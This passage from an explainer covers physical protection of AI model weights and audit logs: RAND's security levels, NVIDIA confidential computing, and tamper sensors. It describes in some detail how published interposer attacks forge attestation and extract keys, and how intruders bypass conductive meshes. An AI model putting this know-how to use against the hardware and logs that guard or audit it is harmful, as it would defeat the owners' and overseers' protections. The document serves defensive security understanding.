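# Physical protection of AI model weights and audit logs on compute hardware

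## What is protected, and from whom?

Physical protection of AI model weights is the part of computer security that deals with people who can touch the machine. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Accelerators, which are chips for AI computation (such as GPUs and TPUs) together with their attached memory, must hold the weights in readable form to use them. Passwords and firewalls do little against someone with physical access to this hardware. Engineers therefore borrow from the older practice of building devices, such as bank card terminals and military cipher machines, that destroy their keys when someone opens them. AI servers also keep audit logs, which record what software ran, who asked for a key and when a cover came off, and these logs need a rather different kind of protection.

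Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), written after interviews with about thirty experts. The report focuses on weights largely because training a model costs far more than running it. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and uses an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for running such a model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The report covers only theft, not altering the weights in place or falsifying records about them, though anyone who relies on the machine has reason to worry about both.

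### The path of the weights through a server

An AI server has an ordinary host processor and several accelerators. The host processor runs the operating system and uses main memory, which sits in modules on the circuit board. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked inside the same package as the chip. Fast links connect the accelerators because a large model usually needs several of them. The server also has a management controller, a separate small computer on the board that lets operators restart the server, update its firmware and read its sensors remotely, even while the host processor is off. The hardware root of trust is a small protected circuit that holds the device's identity key and checks its firmware at start-up.

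The weights are first stored encrypted, on a drive or in the cloud. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives a reference design for what happens next. A key management service holds the decryption key separately from the weights. On the server, the program that loads the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory neither the machine's owner nor its operating system should be able to read or change. On a modern server chip, a TEE can be a whole virtual machine that the administrator can start and stop but cannot look into.

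To get the key for the weights, the program sends the key service an attestation, which is a statement signed by the hardware. The attestation identifies the device and contains a fresh public key and hashes of the software the device runs. The service checks the signature and hashes, encrypts the key for the weights with the public key, and sends it back. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it. If the software were different, the hashes would not match and the service would not send the key.

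Some accelerators have their own TEE and can fetch the key themselves, so the host only forwards ciphertext it cannot read. With others, the host decrypts the weights inside its TEE and re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator. Accelerators without such features can still be attached to the host's TEE, but then the weights cross the connection unencrypted, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as not airtight. The industry calls this use of TEEs confidential computing.

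| Part | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Drive or cloud storage | Encrypted |
| Host processor and main memory | Encrypted throughout if the accelerator fetches the key; otherwise readable inside the host's TEE |
| Connection from host to accelerator | Encrypted, unless the accelerator lacks the feature |
| Accelerator and its HBM | Plaintext |
| Links between accelerators | Depends on the product |
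| Management controller | No weights, but control over power and firmware |
| Root of trust | No weights, but the identity key behind every attestation |

Every route ends with plaintext in the accelerator's own memory. Intermediate results constantly cross the links between accelerators, and in some set-ups slices of the weights do too, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their analysis and treat the accelerator as a single device.

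### What encryption does and does not buy

The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 TB, while the 256-bit key that protects them takes up 32 bytes. The key's small size makes it much easier to protect, because the defender can keep it in a chip the size of a fingernail, surround the chip with sensors, and erase the key almost at once.

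The key that decrypts the weights is also easier to steal than the weights themselves because it is much smaller. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a chip's power draw or radio emission, that varies with the data the chip handles. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are too large for the channel's low capacity. At an illustrative rate of one bit per second, leaking the key would take a little over four minutes, while leaking the weights would take about 250,000 years. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but they were encrypted so that they could be stored in less well-guarded places.

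The weights must be decrypted to be used, so an intruder can wait for the machine to decrypt them instead of breaking the cipher. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on numbers without decrypting them, would remove this weak point, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that running a large model requires. RAND notes that someone who gets to an ordinary computer once can leave behind a device that records passwords or copies data the next time a legitimate user logs in, and that a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs $180. Thieves posing as overnight janitors tried a similar attack at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, fitting keystroke recorders to the computers in the hope of stealing hundreds of millions of pounds.

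If a cloud service holds the decryption key, an attacker who takes over the right administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without physical access to a server. For its two highest security levels, RAND therefore wants the hardware to generate the key inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and keep it there. This blocks the attack through the administrator's account, but it puts the key in a machine that an intruder could physically reach. So RAND also asks that the TEE withstand physical attack, which is much harder to provide.

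### Locks, seals and alarms

A small steel box with a 32-byte key inside can illustrate the main terms for tamper protection. Tamper resistance is construction that makes the box hard to open or probe, such as hard resin poured over the circuit. Tamper evidence is construction that leaves a trace when the box is opened, such as a numbered foil seal that tears, and it only helps if somebody checks the seal. Tamper detection uses sensors, such as a switch under the lid, to register an intrusion while it happens. Tamper response is the automatic action that follows detection, such as cutting power to the memory chip that holds the key. The response is usually meant to achieve zeroisation, the deliberate erasure of a secret so that nobody can recover it, for example by overwriting all 32 bytes with zeros.

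A hardware security module (HSM), which banks and certificate authorities buy ready-made, is a sealed device that stores and uses cryptographic keys and erases them if someone opens it. Its casing is its security boundary, the physical surface inside which secrets may exist unencrypted. An AI server's boundary has to enclose at least every accelerator package with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and also the links if they carry plaintext, which makes the protected object much larger and hotter than an HSM.

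### Weights and logs need opposite alarms

Weights need secrecy and integrity. Integrity means that nobody has altered them unnoticed, which matters because an altered model may keep working while serving someone else's purposes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for one. Weights don't need to survive in any particular machine, because the owner normally has another encrypted copy. If an alarm destroys the key in one server, the result is some downtime and a repair.

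Audit logs need nearly the opposite protection from model weights. Some entries may be confidential, but a log is useful because it is accurate and survives a break-in. The most valuable entries are those recorded while someone had the hardware's cover off. A tamper alarm should therefore erase the key to the weights but preserve the log.

If a tamper alarm erased the audit log along with the weights, someone who had misused the machine could destroy the evidence by opening the case. Weights and logs also need protection from different people. A company has strong reason to guard its own weights, but the person with the most to gain from a false log may be the machine's operator. RAND treats logs mainly as a way to catch weight thieves, and calls for hardware-level protection of monitoring logs only from its fourth security level upwards.

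### The adversaries

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The last two columns below show how feasible two physical attacks are for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), based on the judgments of RAND's experts.

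| Class and level | Resources, up to | Reaching a sensitive system in person | Defeating its hardware protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1: amateurs | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 / SL2: professional opportunists | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 / SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million | 3 | 1 |
| OC4 / SL4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 3 | 2 |
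| OC5 / SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | 4 | 3 |

The score for reaching a system assumes a company with only basic security, while the score for defeating hardware protection assumes that the protection exists. Both are rough averages from mid-2024, and the experts disagreed widely about physical attacks. Still, the difference between the columns is the best short argument for anti-tamper hardware, because the experts thought a criminal group or an insider had a fair chance of getting to the machine but very little chance of getting through a hardened one. The single 1, for OC3, is also the entry that most needs checking against real attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the classes unchanged and only renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them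 from a new set for research know-how.

RAND's single scale leaves out how long the attacker can work on the machine undisturbed, which matters a good deal for sealed hardware. The months and years in the table are the length of the whole operation. A rich agency may get four minutes alone with a server, while a small company that owns the server gets years.

A thief has only minutes on the premises, but that is enough to pull out a drive or carry off a server, as robbers did at a Chicago data facility where they overpowered the guard. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Afterward the thief can work on the hardware for as long as he likes, but it has lost power, and if the encryption key was only in volatile memory, he can't read the data. He can sometimes recover the key if he acts quickly. In a cold boot attack, one of the techniques that RAND lists, the attacker freezes the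 memory chips so that they hold their contents a little longer, then restarts the computer with software that reads out the keys.

A technician also has minutes with the hardware, but his access is legitimate and repeated, and the power is on. He can fit an interposer, a circuit board placed between two components to observe or change the signals between them, and collect the results at the next service visit. RAND cites press reports that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme used several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz. Nevo names insiders with legitimate physical access as a particular reason to invest in hardware security.

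The hostile owner can work on the machine for months with no guard to interrupt. This threat arises whenever a developer installs its model on a customer's premises, or when an outside party wants trustworthy records from a machine it does not control. The owner controls the power, temperature and network connection, and can buy an identical machine to practice on and ruin. Months also allow time for laboratory methods such as dissolving a chip's package with acid, disturbing its voltage or clock until it skips an instruction, or firing a laser at a single transistor. These methods require skill and equipment, so an owner with OC2 resources may still fail even with months to work.

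A supplier can spend months with a machine's design and build a weakness into it before delivery. The CIA and German intelligence did this for decades through Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that they had secretly bought. Seals and tamper sensors don't detect this kind of attack because nobody has to open the finished machine.

A state can take any of these roles, or several at once. It can bribe the technician, pressure the supplier or, in the extreme case, take the owner's place by force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. In most of its analysis, RAND assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it says the task is significantly harder for organisations whose own government might be the attacker.

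The physical measures get stricter at each level. SL2 requires guarded data centres and a visitor log, and SL3 adds routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. SL4 adds confidential computing, where available, and bans devices near the servers. SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters and rigorous inspection of the equipment. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker guesses that most leading AI companies were then somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, but calls this only an informed opinion because nobody states it publicly. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible (a separate SL5 Standard followed in 2026), and Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. One of the missing pieces RAND lists is a device like an HSM but with an interface made for machine learning,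 which nobody sells.

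## What do today's AI servers protect against someone at the machine?

At its fourth security level, RAND calls for confidential computing, which for AI servers mostly means NVIDIA's version. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and later extended it to Blackwell and Rubin. It is meant to keep the weights from whoever runs the server, even an administrator with full control of the operating system. Someone who opens the case has a better chance of getting the weights than that administrator, mainly through the ordinary memory modules beside the host processor, which are much easier to attack than the GPU.

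### From power-on to a running model

NVIDIA publishes only overviews of the scheme, and most of its firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents.

Trust in the GPU starts with a device identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Each chip has a different key, nobody can change it later, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU powers up, another small processor completes its own secure boot, then checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU's control processor before starting it. The GPU switches to confidential mode, where it reserves a protected region of its memory and a firewall blocks the host's access to control registers.

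A GPU in this mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, which runs on the host processor using either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both technologies encrypt the virtual machine's share of main memory with a key that stays inside the processor. Intel's older SGX does the same for a single program, and TDX still depends on an SGX program to certify its attestation keys. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine and negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. The driver and GPU then use this secret to derive the keys that protect the data they send each other.

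The next step is attestation, in which the GPU signs a report on its identity and the firmware it started with, and the host processor signs one on the virtual machine. NVIDIA runs a verification service that compares both reports with known-good values. If the reports match those values, a key broker releases the key for the weights into the virtual machine's protected memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this key release for models running on a customer's own premises.

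The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a host and its add-on cards. In a server with several GPUs, data also crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On the H100 server that Gu and colleagues used, confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time. Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

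Attestation normally happens once, at start-up. It covers firmware and software but not wiring, so a server with an extra circuit board between its processor and its memory can pass.

### What protects the memory on the GPU?

The whole model sits in HBM while it runs, so it matters whether HBM holds plaintext or ciphertext. Gu and colleagues write that on Hopper, code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory. Access controls stop the host from reading that memory, and the chip's package stops everyone else.

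NVIDIA's description of Blackwell covers the fused key, attestation and NVLink encryption but does not mention encrypting HBM. The company's zero-trust article mentions "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on host processors paired with GPUs, but the phrase would be accurate even if only the host's main memory were encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but it studies speed and assumes the security guarantee holds. For Rubin, VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA encrypts every bus in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Buses carry data between components, so encrypting them does not show whether data stored in memory is also encrypted.

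| Generation | Host to GPU | GPU to GPU | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not available on the server Gu and colleagues tested | Plaintext behind access controls |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted for up to 8 GPUs | NVIDIA's description mentions no encryption |
| Rubin (NVL72) | Encrypted | Encrypted across 72 GPUs | VentureBeat's description mentions no encryption |

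The safest assumption for all three generations is access control without encryption, though for Blackwell and Rubin it rests on silence.

NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, replace the GPU's firmware, read and alter PCIe traffic, or pull the GPU out of the server. The model excludes attacks on availability, since whoever controls the host can always switch it off. It also excludes opening the chip's package to probe the HBM or the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip, because modern packages stack many dense layers. Those obstacles would stop a technician with only minutes at the server, but a hostile owner with months and a supply of spare GPUs could ruin several and keep trying. The attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that Gu and colleagues list use other routes,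 such as electromagnetic emissions, shared caches and injected code.

VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's approach with AMD's Helios rack, for which AMD prioritises open standards for the connections between chips. It describes no comparable encryption in Helios. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips run mostly in those companies' own data centres, so a customer has to trust the same company for both the chip and the building. If an accelerator has no TEE of its own, the only option is to let the weights leave the host unencrypted, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic called not airtight.

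### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel host. They kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same, restarted the server between runs, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the use of TDX. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but the paired design is good.

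| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it, and the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the host to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one by one made each step take 2.41 times as long as without protection. Recording the commands in advance and submitting them as one batch cut that to 1.04 times. Batching doesn't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and that delay accounts for the slowdown in training.

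In NVIDIA's own test, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 server running Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the lowest throughput in its table is 92.5% of normal. This slowdown is still small compared with the benefit of protecting a valuable model from theft.

### A manifest for releasing keys

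A developer may want to let a customer run a model without letting the customer copy it. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange that follows the same pattern as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The key broker issues a challenge, a random value that it accepts only once, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The host processor must sign a report that includes the challenge, and so must the GPU if the developer's conditions require it. Before releasing the key, the broker also checks that the certificates behind the signatures have not been revoked.

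The developer can also withdraw access later. That stops further key releases, but it can't recall plaintext weights that somebody has already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD confidential servers in commercial clouds. The public test suite is a weaker check because its 91 tests cover only the protocol's logic, using made-up certificates, and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

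The standard also inherits a limit of attestation. A signature made with a secret key is the same wherever it is computed, so someone who has extracted a processor's signing key can forge reports on an ordinary laptop, and the broker can't detect the forgery. Revocation helps only after someone has noticed the theft. OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

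### Two things the encryption leaves out

Those attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt main memory. Suppose that memory address 40 holds a setting, Y or N, that decides whether a program may read a file. The processor stores Y as the ciphertext 7F and N as C2. (Real systems encrypt 16 bytes at a time, but the principle is the same.)

The first weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. As long as the key stays the same, a given value at a given address always encrypts to the same result. Y at address 40 always becomes 7F, although it looks different at address 41 because the processor mixes the address into the calculation. Someone who sees the memory at address 40 change from 7F to C2 and back to 7F knows that the setting has returned to its original value. If they also know that the program started with Y, they know the setting is Y again without breaking the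 cipher.

Freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it, is also missing. Suppose the processor changes the setting from Y to N, but an intruder stops the new ciphertext from reaching memory, so address 40 still holds the old ciphertext, 7F. The processor later reads 7F, decrypts it correctly to Y, and lets the program read the file.

The two gaps need separate remedies. If each write produced a different ciphertext, watching the memory would reveal much less, but an old ciphertext could still decrypt correctly. To reject old data, the processor would also have to track which version is current.

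### Four attacks on the memory modules

In 2025 and 2026, researchers exploited these gaps by placing interposers between the processor and its memory modules. DDR4 is an older generation of server memory, and current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Direct access to the hardware | About $1,000 | Attestation keys extracted | Varying ciphertext |
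| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Direct access to the motherboard | Under $50 | Protected SGX memory read and changed; SEV-SNP attestation falsified | Varying ciphertext; integrity and freshness checks |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Direct access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation and signing keys extracted | Varying ciphertext |
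| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | TDX attestation forged and protected memory read; narrower effect on SEV-SNP | Freshness check |

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that only observes memory traffic. According to Intel, the team compiled a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their plaintexts, which works for data with few possible values. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the team recovered cryptographic keys from the memory traffic alone. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the set-up at about $1,000.

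Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, but only after the processor has checked for this at start-up. The attacker can then use one address to copy or replace what the processor stored at the other. KU Leuven (2025) says that data centre maintenance staff are among those who could carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace.

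Both attacks worked only on older memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the passive attack to DDR5, targeting the Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Earlier work had estimated that observing server memory cost around $170,000, but this team used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The attack on that key shows how much damage repeated ciphertexts can do. In ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, the signer has a secret key $x$ and picks a new random number $k$ for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

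$$s = k^{-1}(h + rx) \bmod n.$$

Here $h$ is a hash of the message and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can therefore calculate the secret key:

$$x = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

The processor handles $k$ a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a small table. Chuang and colleagues collected the ciphertexts of the entries and matched them against the one in use at each step, which gave them $k$ piece by piece. A single signing operation was enough to reveal the Intel key. With it they could sign false SGX or TDX reports for software that ran with no protection, and the machine they took it from had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, where a new feature hides ciphertext from the host's software but not from someone reading the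 memory bus.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes some of the practical obstacles to using DDR5 interposers. Earlier ones were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new interposer is a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The attacker needs physical access only to install the board and does everything else in software.

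On TDX, the team applied this to the tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's firmware normally fills a new table with empty entries. If those writes vanish, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier, and his own virtual machine can reach any address in memory. The researchers used this in two ways:

- They replaced the start-up measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.
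- They switched someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext, and restored the original data. Each attempt at the switch had a 50% chance of success.

The attack could read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. An optional, stricter integrity mode blocks this, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also notes, but the forged measurement works in both modes. For a scheme like the Weight Custody Manifest, the forgery is worse than the limit its makers acknowledge. The processor itself signs the false report, using a key that never leaves it.

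RAND estimates that a crime syndicate or an insider, with up to $1 million, has only a low chance of defeating hardware protection (1 out of 5). Given these results, that estimate looks too low for a server that relies on TDX or SEV-SNP, though it may still be right for a purpose-built sealed device. The equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateurs. DDRop's $159 somewhat understates the full cost, because it excludes assembly and the research by a team of nine people from universities and Google. But that team has published its designs and code, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the research. An attacker still needs both control of the host's software and physical access to the machine. An owner has both, and a gang with a bribed system administrator might too.

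### From the host to the GPU

None of the four attacks touches the GPU. But Gu and colleagues conclude that a compromised virtual machine on the host undermines the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure it.

An even simpler attack is to forge the attestation. The attacker uses a stolen Intel key to sign a report that identifies his own ordinary program as an approved TDX virtual machine and contains his public key. He also needs a genuine NVIDIA report for the GPU, but it can come from another computer. Chuang and colleagues showed that this works with dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. They passed its check with an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine while running the workload without any TEE. A broker that trusted the two reports would encrypt the key for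 the weights to the attacker's public key. He could then decrypt the weights on any computer, without extracting the GPU's identity key from its fuses. SecurityWeek's coverage of TEE.fail also noted that keys stolen from the host processor can compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing.

Keeping intruders out of the building isn't sufficient either, because some attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP. AMD's chips contain a secure processor that sets up the memory protections at start-up. The attacker changes the internal routing so that this processor reads from and writes to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. Its checks succeed even though the protections were never in place. A malicious host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation.

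### The vendors' replies

AMD plans no mitigations for the TEE.fail attack because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but like AMD, it puts such attacks outside its threat model. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to the Battering RAM attack by urging customers to protect their machines physically and pointing to a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors as additional protection. Both companies also said the DDRop attack was out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

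NVIDIA's stated exclusion is narrower, covering sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. But NVIDIA's scheme depends on Intel's or AMD's, so their exclusion of interposers also applies to it.

The vendors' position has some merit, because no product stops every physical attack and a cloud company can keep strangers away from its servers with guards and locks. Inside such a building, confidential computing still hampers a remote intruder or a curious administrator. Memory encryption also helps against someone who steals a memory module and tries to read the data left in it after the power is off.

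Critics answer that the industry doesn't sell the technology this way. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes. The provider's employees have physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues add suppliers, who could plant an interposer before delivery, and governments, which could compel access. Chuang and colleagues found the gap widest in blockchain networks, where anyone may join with a machine at home if its attestation is valid, and operators can profit directly from attacking their own machines.

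NVIDIA's zero-trust article creates much the same problem for AI. It proposes running proprietary models on customers' premises and promises to keep the weights from the owner of the infrastructure. It lists application flaws and service interruptions among the things the design doesn't protect against, but not physical attacks. Yet the design depends on host processors whose threat models exclude an owner who uses an interposer. A developer that takes the promise literally would be relying on the customer's honesty or physical security.

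### What would a repair take?

Software can't fix the weakness in the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel ruled out changing the encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. Servers already in use will keep the weakness until someone replaces them.

Intel's SGX offered better protection on older desktop and laptop processors, where it varied the encryption with every write. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that this version resisted such attacks. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. It could also protect only a limited amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the move to deterministic encryption as a way to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

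To vary the encryption and recognise old data, the processor can keep a counter for every block of memory and increase it with each write. A terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so at 8 bytes each the counters would fill 125 GB. They don't fit inside the processor, so they have to be stored in main memory, where an intruder could roll them back along with the data. The processor must then check the counters against a small value kept on the chip, and each check can require more memory accesses. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that newer products use encryption without counters to avoid the extra storage and traffic.

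A message authentication code, a short checksum that only the holder of a secret key can calculate, adds less overhead. The processor stores one with each block of memory and can detect if someone has altered the data. These codes normally take up memory and bandwidth, but Intel's TDX avoids most of that overhead by storing them in chips that servers already have for correcting memory errors. The codes don't provide freshness, because if someone puts back an old block with its old code, the two still match. *SecDDR* proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory modules instead, to secure memory with less overhead. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, and proposes certificates showing which organisation manages a machine as a stopgap.

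Moving the host's memory into the processor's package, as GPU makers already do with HBM, would leave no exposed modules to tap, but it would reduce capacity. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a B200 has about 183 GB usable, while a host's main memory can exceed a terabyte.

Accelerators could also protect model weights without relying on the host's security, by fetching the key themselves. If the key broker relied only on the accelerator's attestation, an attacker couldn't get the weights by tapping a host memory module or forging the host's attestation report. NVIDIA's current design doesn't work this way, because its GPUs need a confidential virtual machine on the host. Even with this approach, the weights would end up in HBM as plaintext, protected only by access controls and the chip package.

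## How does hardware detect that someone is opening it?

An interposer attack begins when somebody opens a server and adds a part, and attestation detects neither step. Ordinary servers have little else that could detect them. According to Götte and Scheuermann's *Can't Touch This* (2022), some have a simple switch under the lid, but their physical security otherwise depends on the lock on the room. HSMs and other sealed devices combine several kinds of sensor. A small supervisory circuit reads them continuously and starts the tamper response when a reading leaves its normal range.

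| Sensor | What it measures | What sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | Whether the cover is in place | Lifting the cover | Holes drilled elsewhere |
| Light sensor | Light inside the case | An opening that lets light in | Work done in the dark |
| Conductive mesh | Electrical resistance of tracks around the board | A cut, a short circuit or a large bypass | Very fine probes and small bypasses |
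| Voltage, clock and temperature monitors | The chip's operating conditions | Values outside the allowed range | A tap that leaves conditions unchanged |
| Radio | How radio waves travel inside a metal case | Foreign objects and moved parts | Places the waves barely reach |
| Spinning mesh | Resistance and speed of rotation | A cut or a slowdown | Attacks close to the shaft |

### Switches and light sensors

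The simplest sensor is a switch that the cover holds down. Lifting the cover releases the switch and breaks a circuit. Some professional equipment relies on this too. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) quotes documentation that describes the hardware security module behind Amazon's cloud key service as having a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch that erases the keys.

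A switch detects only the movement of one part, so it won't detect someone drilling through another wall. Someone who can reach the switch can also hold it down or bridge its contacts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) took apart two models of card payment terminal. In the Ingenico i3300, a wall of sensor tracks shielded the switch from drilling. Four more contacts sat under the keypad panel, each inside a conductive ring wired to the battery, presumably so that an intruder couldn't bridge them by injecting a conductive liquid. The Dione Xtreme had only one simple contact, and an intruder could disable the detection by bridging easily accessible pads on the circuit board.

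The inside of a closed case is dark, so a light sensor there can detect an opening in any wall. But an intruder who knows about the sensor can defeat it by working in the dark, so designers use it to back up other sensors.

### How a mesh registers a hole

A conductive mesh protects whole surfaces, and on the best devices it surrounds the board on every side. It consists of thin tracks that carry a small current and wind back and forth across a flexible foil or a layer of circuit board. A drill that goes through the mesh should cut a track and interrupt the current.

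The narrower the tracks, the smaller the drill the mesh can catch. If the tracks and the gaps between them are equally wide, a drill narrower than three track widths can pass through a gap and only shave the tracks on either side. If a second layer of tracks covers the gaps in the first, a drill two track widths across is certain to cut a track. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, cites a test rule for card payment equipment that sets the track width at about 0.15 mm, so a two-layer mesh should catch a 0.3 mm drill. A single hole that small is of little use in a well-designed device. The paper estimates that an intruder would need a hole of 3 to 6 mm to get at a chip and dissolve its packaging.

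Suppose a mesh covers an area of 100 by 100 mm with one long track, which has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. If a drill cuts the track, the current stops and the monitor registers it at once. A careful intruder therefore exposes a few tracks, solders a bypass around the spot, and only then makes the hole. The current keeps flowing, but it skips a short stretch of track. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a patch of 5 by 5 mm reduces the resistance by

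$$\frac{5 \times 5}{100 \times 100} = 0.25\%,$$

which is 2.5 ohms in this example. To notice such a small drop, the monitor needs a precision of at least 9 bits, or about one part in 500.

Temperature changes make the measurement harder. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so if the tracks are copper, warming the mesh by 0.6 degrees adds 2.5 ohms and hides the bypass. The monitor can correct for this with a thermometer or a reference track. Some drift remains because the mesh doesn't warm evenly and its materials age.

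### Setting the threshold

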